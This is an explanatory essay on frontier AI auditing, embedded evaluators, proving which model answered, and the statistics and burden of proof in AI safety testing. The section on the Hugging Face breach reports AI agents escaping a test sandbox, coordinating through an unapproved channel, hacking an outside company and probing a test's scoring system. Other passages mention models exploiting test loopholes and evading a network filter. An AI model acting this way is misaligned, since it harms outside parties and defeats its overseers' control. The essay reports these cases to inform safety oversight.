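Many industries use independent auditors to check companies' claims without publishing the companies' secrets. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose the same for frontier developers. An auditor would verify a company's safety claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole organisation, including internal deployment, security and decision-making, because even a flawless test of one model provides no information about the others. Brundage's institute, AVERI, works on AI auditing, so he has a stake in the proposal.

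Audits differ in how far the auditor has to trust the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company. They recommend this level as a baseline for frontier developers.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more access to non-public information, a fuller view of risks across the company and less need to rely on its statements. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
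- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

An AAL-1 auditor could judge whether Larch's test results supported its conclusion, but would mostly have to trust that Larch had supplied the right model and all the results. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most evaluators had less access than that. They had the same access as ordinary users and wrote one-off assessments under confidential contracts that differed from company to company.

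To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report. Because developers update their systems often, each finding would state the conditions under which it held and would lapse when those conditions changed.

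METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the nearest existing equivalent. Brundage and colleagues count one of them, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), among the first AAL-1 audits. For that review, Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust a say in these reviews, so management no longer has sole choice of the reviewer.

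The reviews became more critical in 2026. METR examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about catastrophic risk. Anthropic planned changes, which METR anticipated in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). According to that review, the reviewers had seen five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

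METR disagreed with Anthropic again over the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had published its report on time would not have assessed whether the models had crossed that threshold.

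### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI. An evaluator who is present while a company trains a model can more easily notice a test that the company leaves out of its reports, or ask employees about a model it hasn't announced.

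On 18 September, Anthropic appointed Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's work will include testing models and their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic conceded that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

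In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR is the only organisation in the highest of three tiers of evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission.

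Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents giving evaluators deep access as a substitute for publishing material that could help malicious users or competitors. METR sees much of this material but cannot publish all of it. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, communications with lawyers and details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

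Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing unnamed sources, that ten days before the announcement Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and they discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

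METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows how much redaction can remove. Over about 11 weeks, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. According to KSL, it concluded that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

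Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drove the acceleration would help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a real difficulty, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position.

McCandlish said the assessment was separate from the embedded-evaluator commitment. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, whereas redactions to reports by METR's embedded staff are limited to the narrower categories. The public may therefore learn more from the embedded staff's reports, but people who cannot see the evidence will still have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

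### Independence, staff and time

AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic chose Accenture as an evaluator and pays it directly, though Anthropic wants the money to come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that neither company addressed the potential conflict in its press release. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter stating that evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier developers, a condition Accenture appears not to meet.

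METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it some free computing power for using their products. METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and some of its own staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that accountants' rules would probably require METR to withdraw, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

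One reply is that few qualified people lack such ties. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. The bias remains even if the ties are hard to avoid. METR's published findings are better evidence in its favour. In the month when Anthropic planned to list its shares, METR said that the company had understated its acceleration. Anthropic could still end METR's access, but outsiders would probably notice and ask why.

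Six people cannot examine everything a frontier developer does. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that large banks get teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. He expects the METR team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, welcomes the arrangement as exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. The two views are compatible, because a small team can find serious problems even if it cannot show that there are no others.

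Evaluators outside the company often have very little time. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its public release and reduced the scope of its work, but then got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

An auditor can also confirm that a company followed its procedures even if those procedures are weak. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where too much depended on the manufacturer certifying its own work. They also use the collapses of Enron and Wirecard to warn against auditors who depend on a few large clients. They recommend that auditors choose their own criteria and actively try to break safeguards instead of working through a checklist. Audits would then test whether the safeguards work, in addition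 to whether the company followed its procedures, at least for dangers that the available tests can detect.

### Proving which model answered

A customer who sends a request to a model over the internet gets back only text. *Sable* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs, lists four kinds of evidence about which model produced the text: statistical fingerprints, having someone else repeat the computation, trusted hardware and mathematical proof.

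A simple statistical test compares a provider's answers with those of a reference copy. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" to a question 70 per cent of the time, and a cheaper substitute does so 50 per cent of the time. A customer asks the question 100 times and, if more than 60 of the answers are "yes", concludes that the provider is using the reference model. The customer will be wrong about 2 per cent of the time, whichever model is answering. If the difference between the models were half as large, the customer would need to ask about four times as many questions to get the same error rate.

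This method needs no cooperation from the provider and reveals only the model's answers. But an outsider rarely has a reference copy of a closed model, and may have to rely on answers that an evaluator saved during testing. A provider could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the model it promised to use. Someone who has the weights can instead rerun a request and compare the results, but a developer will give the weights only to someone it trusts.

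Trusted hardware can let someone check a model without seeing its weights. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that runs only approved software. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a statement of what is running with its own secret key, and outsiders can check the signature. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that an evaluator could confirm that a deployed model is the one that was tested by checking that the same code and weights ran in the protected environment both times.

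AVERI used this approach to test Google's Gemini, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI and Google approved the code in advance. AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's weights then entered a protected environment on Google's computers, which kept each party's material hidden from the other. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the results. It gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score, so the test demonstrated the method, but the public did not learn how safe Gemini was.

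Modern processors and some AI chips already support attestation, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. Its weakness is that the chip's key must stay secret even though the chip is in the building of the company being checked. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

Checking a cryptographic proof doesn't require trusting a chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic and academic collaborators released on 2 November 2026. The provider publishes a commitment, a mathematical fingerprint of the model's weights, and then supplies a proof with each reply. Anyone who has the fingerprint, the question and the reply can use the proof to check that the committed weights produced the reply, without seeing the weights. If the provider used a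 different model, the check fails.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta. Preparing a commitment that covers roughly 16 million requests took about 39 minutes. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that models process, was about 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Producing proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

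A provider could prove a sample of its replies rather than all of them. On those figures, proving one in a thousand would add about 7 per cent to its GPU time. If the provider used another model for 1 per cent of its replies, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the substitution (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The provider would have to record its replies before learning which ones it must prove.

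FlashProve is far from ready for that. It handles requests of at most 1,024 tokens and hides a model's weights but not its architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Its proofs also cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while providers normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Researchers examined 192 replies from ordinary floating-point models, and none matched the whole-number version's top choice at every position, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. An honest provider could therefore fail an exact check. Song claims to have solved this with a design that works alongside normal serving methods, but the supporting results are Song's own. Anthropic has not announced plans to build FlashProve into its commercial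 services.

Even a perfect proof would establish only that certain weights produced a certain reply. It would help an evaluator only if they had tested those same weights, and they still would not know what other models the company was running. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check this, called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, a verifier re-runs some of the work to check the register, and the company then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for anything forbidden. They devised this for large training runs under agreements between states, and consider it difficult. The verifier would have to re-run the work in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak it.

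### Reports from employees

Employees can reveal things that an outside evaluator would not know to ask about, such as an unlogged test or a model missing from the inventory. Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work for a wide range of claims and that both have strong precedent. But an employee may know only some of the facts, fear for their career, or hold shares that would lose value if they spoke up. A report usually gives an investigator somewhere to look, but the investigator still needs access to the company's records.

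California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to a colleague with the power to investigate. These channels are confidential, so an employee can disclose a trade secret to an official without making it public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other engineers have to rely mainly on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct and so may not cover a report that a developer is deploying a dangerous model.

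### Pledges and legal powers

On 29 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. A company could claim to have kept the pledge whether it gave an evaluator four days or a permanent office. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators, and that changing this would require laws that mandate outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

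California's law requires disclosure but no outside audit. The largest developers must publish their safety frameworks, describe the part outside evaluators played in assessing each new frontier model they release, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law forbids materially false statements about whether a company is following its framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If Larch's claim were false, it could therefore be illegal, but someone would have to discover that it was false before the company could be penalized.

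The European Union's AI Act recommends, but doesn't require, that large developers use outside evaluators, NPR reported. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce the Act itself. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through experts it appoints, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Unlike an embedded evaluator, the Commission doesn't need the developer's invitation. But the Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, so it's doubtful that the Commission could use these powers over a model that an American developer uses only internally.

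American state laws may not last in their present form. Anthropic shared with Congress a draft bill, later leaked, that would override significant parts of them. Critics read the draft as also making it very hard for the federal government to block a deployment. Anthropic had modelled it on the Frontier Act, a federal proposal, and Mowshowitz judged it stronger than that act in some ways and weaker in others. Because it would displace so much state law, he did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing.

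## Why danger is hard to prove before harm occurs

Before releasing a model, a developer may send it thousands of dangerous requests and find that it refuses them all. How reassuring this is depends on how many requests the developer sent and how closely they resembled those users will send.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a fraction p of requests, and each test request is an independent random draw from the requests that users will send. The chance that n tests all produce safe answers is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a failure rate as reasonably compatible with that result if it would produce the result at least 5 per cent of the time, so the highest compatible rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the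 failure rate, and the formula is called the rule of three.

After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but a developer with no other evidence cannot rule out 0.1 per cent. At ten million uses a day, that rate would produce 10,000 dangerous answers. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to turn test results into expected failures, and cautions that the calculation assumes independent uses under fixed conditions.

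*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind back to 1934, and medical researchers have long used the rule of three for side effects that do not appear in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require companies to use this rule. If none of 1,500 patients has a particular reaction, the company can claim only that it probably affects fewer than one patient in 500. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied. The same question applies to AI tests, because software often grades the answers and can miss dangerous ones. If it misses half of them, the upper bound after 3,000 apparently clean tests is 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1.

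Testing for very rare failures takes an enormous number of trials. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that they caused no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers at the time. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the industry would have to find other ways to test its cars.

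Testing a language model is much cheaper than driving a car, but people use models far more often. To show that a model used ten million times a day would fail at most once a year on average, a developer would need about 11 billion tests with no failures.

Small tests can provide useful evidence about common failures, but much less about rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research arm of the security company APIsec, compares a model that fails at some unacceptable rate with one that fails half as often. Suppose an observer initially thinks a model is equally likely to be either one. If the unacceptable rate is 1 per cent and the model has no failures on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used public test, the probability that it is the worse model falls from 50 to about 7 per cent. If the rate is 0.1 per cent, the same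 result lowers the probability only to about 44 per cent. At 0.001 per cent, even 100,000 tests without a failure would lower it only to about 38 per cent.

Kaur concludes that current public tests are large enough for common kinds of harm but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. For the rarest harms, developers should stop building bigger tests and look for other kinds of evidence. However, the failure rates in these calculations are assumptions. Nobody has good measurements of how often frontier models would give real help with a biological weapon, so it is unclear which of these cases applies.

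### When users differ from testers

If users send different requests from the ones in the test, a clean test record puts no upper bound on how often the model fails in use. For example, a model might give dangerous answers only to requests written in a particular code. A test with no coded requests would show no failures, whether it had 3,000 requests or 3 million, even if the model failed every time someone used the code.

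Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The test requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. This is limited evidence that the tests are unrealistic, because their designers were trying to imitate attackers, and most people in the collection were using chatbots for ordinary purposes. Checking how well the tests imitate attackers would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

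Test requests are also seldom independent, because their writers often produce many variations on one template. Suppose 3,000 requests come in groups of 25, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4. The 3,000 requests are equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 to about 0.34 per cent.

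Attackers keep trying requests until one works and then tell others about it, so their requests are not a random sample. Users can also change the system. No number of tests in March could have established an upper limit on the failure rate of Larch's model in June, after people had connected it to the step-by-step software.

### Forecasting rare failures

Counting failures ignores how close a model came to failing on the requests it handled well. A language model produces its answers partly by chance, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of a dangerous answer to each test request, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular piece of dangerous text. It uses these estimates to forecast failures that have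 not yet happened.

Most of these probabilities are close to zero, but a few are higher, and the highest tends to rise as the number of requests grows. The method relies on this rise being regular. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −ln(−ln Q(n)) increases roughly linearly with ln n. They fit a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger n. With 1,000 test requests, for example, they can measure how the probability rises between the top 1 per cent and the top 0.1 per cent, then use this to forecast the highest probability likely among 100,000 requests.

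They tried the method on Anthropic models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. In a broader set of forecasts of the single most dangerous request, the method gave too low a figure in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the more serious errors because they may lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

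Jones and colleagues also found that a model can be risky even when no single request reliably produces a dangerous answer. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of producing one, someone who makes 30,000 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one. That person still has to recognise the correct answer among thousands of refusals and mistakes, which an expert would find easier than a beginner.

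The forecasts covered deployments only up to about a thousand times larger than the test, because checking them required generating the extra requests. To forecast billions of uses, a developer would have to assume that the line stays straight well beyond the range anyone has checked. The test requests and the later ones also came from the same source, and no attacker adapted to the model's answers. The method makes rare failures easier to anticipate, but a developer that overlooks a whole kind of request will still underestimate the risk.

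### What capability tests can miss

A capability test measures what a model can do, often with its safeguards switched off, rather than how often it misbehaves. The results give a lower bound on the model's abilities, because a repeatable success shows that the model has an ability, while a failure shows only that the tester did not find a way to bring it out.

Better instructions, extra tools or further training may later raise a model's performance. Bengio and colleagues report that much of the recent progress in AI has come from post-training. Developers can also improve a model's performance on difficult problems without changing its weights by letting it use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers.

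Testers can learn more from a failed attempt to elicit a dangerous ability if they have already tried the same method on a model known to have it. Kaur gives an invented example in which a method succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. One failed attempt then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. That is stronger evidence than thousands of routine test requests could provide when the failure is rare. If the method also succeeds against 85 per cent of acceptable models, a failed attempt divides the odds by only 1.5. According to Kaur, developers often build suitable comparison models but almost never publish how well their methods work on them.

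Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, Bengio and colleagues warn, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until after release.

Capability tests can also exaggerate danger. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a real pathogen, so they use proxies, such as virology exam questions. Leading models outperform experts on several of these exams. But specialists write the questions in technical language, and a model that answers them well may be much less useful to a beginner who does not know what to ask or cannot recognise a wrong answer. Laboratory work also takes manual skills that are hard to learn from text. A high score is a good reason to investigate further, but it does not show that the model would enable anyone to cause harm.

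### The evidence on biological weapons

Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that after nine months of considerable effort, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He had helped design policies that relied on models crossing a single, clear line, early enough to leave time to prevent serious risk but late enough for evidence of danger to persuade governments to act. He concluded that he had been wrong to expect this. He had little reason to invent a difficulty that counted against his own work, although it also supported Anthropic's decision to loosen its policy that month.

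*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on whether AI models help beginners in a laboratory. It describes a randomised trial of 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models before learning which group they were in.

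Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory, in four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy. Three tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus, and the other two tested measuring liquids and analysing genetic material. Nobody told the participants which materials to use, and the judges did not know which group had produced each result.

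The study mainly measured how many people completed the three central tasks. With AI models, 4 of 77 did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference well within what chance could produce. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

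Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, but the 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 includes the possibility that AI made success less likely. They put the probability of any benefit at about 85 per cent. Participants with AI also tended to get further before failing. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more participants reached the step with AI than without it.

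The trial was too small to settle the matter because so few people succeeded. Its designers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. They calculated that, at the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 per cent success rate would require roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

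The models' mistakes may explain part of the result. They often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and wrong materials for assembling them. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used the models more did not do noticeably better. More practised users might have done better. The participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, all of which a person trying to make a weapon would have to do.

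Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. The newest models in the trial dated from August 2025. Later models may make fewer mistakes, and users may connect them to better software. The grant-maker Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the study. Both advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main question before the trial began, which made it difficult to switch to a more convenient one afterwards.

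A sceptic can point out that beginners in the trial who had unrestricted access to the best models of the time were no better at completing the central tasks. Someone who thinks the danger is serious can reply that the trial did not rule out a large benefit and that models have improved since. Both are right about the trial, but their disagreement also depends on how many people would try to make a weapon, which the trial did not measure.

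Suppose that 100 people a year try to make a dangerous pathogen, and that without AI each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. On average, one would succeed every 100 years. If AI multiplied each person's chances by 1.42, there would be a success about every 70 years, and if by 2.62, about every 38 years. If AI also encouraged ten times as many people to try, those intervals would fall to about seven and four years. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that even a precise estimate of how much AI helps one person would not be enough to determine how dangerous a model is to society.

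### The burden of proof

When the evidence is this unclear, the decision about releasing a model may depend on who has to prove their case. If developers must show that the model is safe, they have to keep strong safeguards on it or withhold it until they have done so. If critics must show that it is dangerous, developers can release it in the meantime.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) puts the burden of proof on developers, both when they release a system and for as long as people use it. One reason is that developers earn the profits while strangers bear much of the risk. Developers also control the models and test records, as METR's difficulties with redacted evidence showed, so critics often cannot get the evidence they need to prove danger. Requiring critics to prove danger would reward companies for running fewer tests or keeping the results private.

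*Taking control* (2023) argues that policies based on tests for dangerous capabilities put the burden of proof in the wrong place, because they let developers continue until a test finds something wrong. It proposes prohibiting training above a certain threshold of computing power unless the developer first shows that its practices keep the risk acceptably low. It compares this with nuclear power, where American regulators set a numerical limit on how much a reactor may add to its neighbours' cancer risk. But it concedes that AI experts do not know how to demonstrate that level of safety. Until they do, the proposal would in effect ban training above the computing threshold.

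*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes a similar rule in which regulators set the acceptable level of risk and developers show that they are below it. Their evidence would include technical tests and cover information security, safety culture and emergency preparations. Developers could present it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (2024) notes that six industries in Britain already use the method. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can see where the argument might fail.

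For example, Larch could claim that releasing its model would not noticeably raise the chance of a beginner making a pathogen. It might argue that the model is not capable enough to help, and that its filters would block dangerous answers anyway. If each argument has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1 per cent. But software that breaks a procedure into short steps could make both arguments wrong, because the model handles short steps better and each step looks harmless to a filter. The chance that both are wrong could then be close to 10 per cent. A reviewer could find this weakness more easily in a written safety case than in a general assurance that the model is safe, but only if the reviewer thought of such software.

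Requiring developers to prove safety has drawbacks too. *AI Risk Skepticism* itself accepts that complete proof is unlikely in some areas, so a strict enough rule would keep every advanced model off the market, including harmless ones. Bengio and colleagues list healthcare, research and education among the fields where AI is already useful. Karnofsky argues that expensive safety measures with little benefit provoke a backlash against safety work in general, and thinks that he and others overestimated how willing politicians would be to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe. This gives reason to doubt that such a rule will pass, though it doesn't show that the rule would be wrong.

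Decision theory allows for burdens of proof between these extremes. In Kaur's version, a developer should release a model only if the expected loss from releasing it is no greater than the expected loss from delaying it. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, the odds that the model is dangerous must be no higher than 1 to 100.

Suppose a regulator thinks releasing a dangerous model is a hundred times worse than withholding an acceptable one, and that the model is equally likely to be either. If a dangerous model would fail 1 per cent of tests and an acceptable one half as many, the regulator needs 915 clean tests to justify release. If the dangerous model would fail only 0.01 per cent of tests, and the acceptable one still half as many, the regulator needs 92,097. A regulator who thought the two errors equally bad would release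 the model without testing it, as would one who accepted the hundredfold ratio but put the initial odds of danger at only 1 to 1,000.

People who argue about the burden of proof may therefore actually be disagreeing about how likely the danger is, or about how bad each mistake would be. An unsafe release could cause an epidemic, while a needless delay could keep a treatment from patients who die waiting for it. For the worst biological risks, a ratio of 100 between these harms is probably too low, because an epidemic could kill millions of people, whereas a developer can end a delay as soon as better evidence arrives. For most other uses of a model, that ratio may be far too high.

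Governments face the same choice when they decide whether to regulate AI, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may commit to measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Hong and colleagues, for example, published the results of their laboratory trial six months after its last session, and had to warn that AI for biologists had already advanced.

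Governments and companies can ease the dilemma by starting with measures that are easy to reverse, such as filters that a developer can loosen if later evidence shows they are unnecessary. Governments can also try to get evidence sooner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what AI researchers in many countries agree on, recommends that governments set up systems for frontier developers to report evidence about shared risks. These reports could include failed tests and minor incidents, which are often the only direct evidence of danger before serious harm occurs.

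### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities and had meant to keep them isolated. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

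METR investigated, and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to learn how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Bengio and colleagues had warned in February that models were exploiting loopholes in their tests more often, and that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks. Anthropic's records contained more specific evidence. When the company reviewed its own test runs, it found break-ins going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported, but it did not disclose them until 30 July. If Anthropic had found and published them in the spring, OpenAI would have had a concrete reason to check whether its own agents could escape from a test.

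Even so, the February warning could not have shown that an attack on an outside company was likely. Exploiting a loophole in a test is very different from breaking into another company's computers, and a developer could reasonably have said that its agents were isolated. After July, OpenAI could no longer claim that. One successful break-in proved that the agents were capable of it, which no number of uneventful test runs could have ruled out.

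OpenAI also became more willing to hold back its work as a precaution. It announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But the breach did not show how often such attacks would happen. To estimate that, OpenAI would need to know how many comparable test runs had ended without a break-in, and be sure that it had not missed other break-ins. In September, an agent in one of its training runs got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped that run as well.

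The breach is also weak evidence about biological weapons, since hacking a company and helping a beginner in a laboratory require different abilities. A company can usually repair its computers after a break-in and study what went wrong, but if the first clear proof that an AI model can help a beginner make a pathogen is an outbreak, that proof will come too late for the people who catch the disease.

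## What holding a system back achieves when others can build it

By withdrawing its model, Larch kept a dangerous ability out of reach for four months, until a competitor published a similar model. One of Larch's directors might conclude that the company had lost its customers for nothing. The reasoning behind that conclusion is the replacement argument:

1. Other developers can build a similar system.
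2. At least one of them will deploy it.
3. Their system will do the harm that the withheld one would have done.
4. Therefore, one developer's restraint does not prevent the harm.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but they may be only partly true. Rivals may need two weeks or two years to build the system, and they may all decide not to deploy it. If one does deploy it, the public may be better prepared by then, or the rival's safeguards may be weaker than the original developer's. A developer that cannot prevent a harm may still be able to delay it.

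### The chance that somebody deploys

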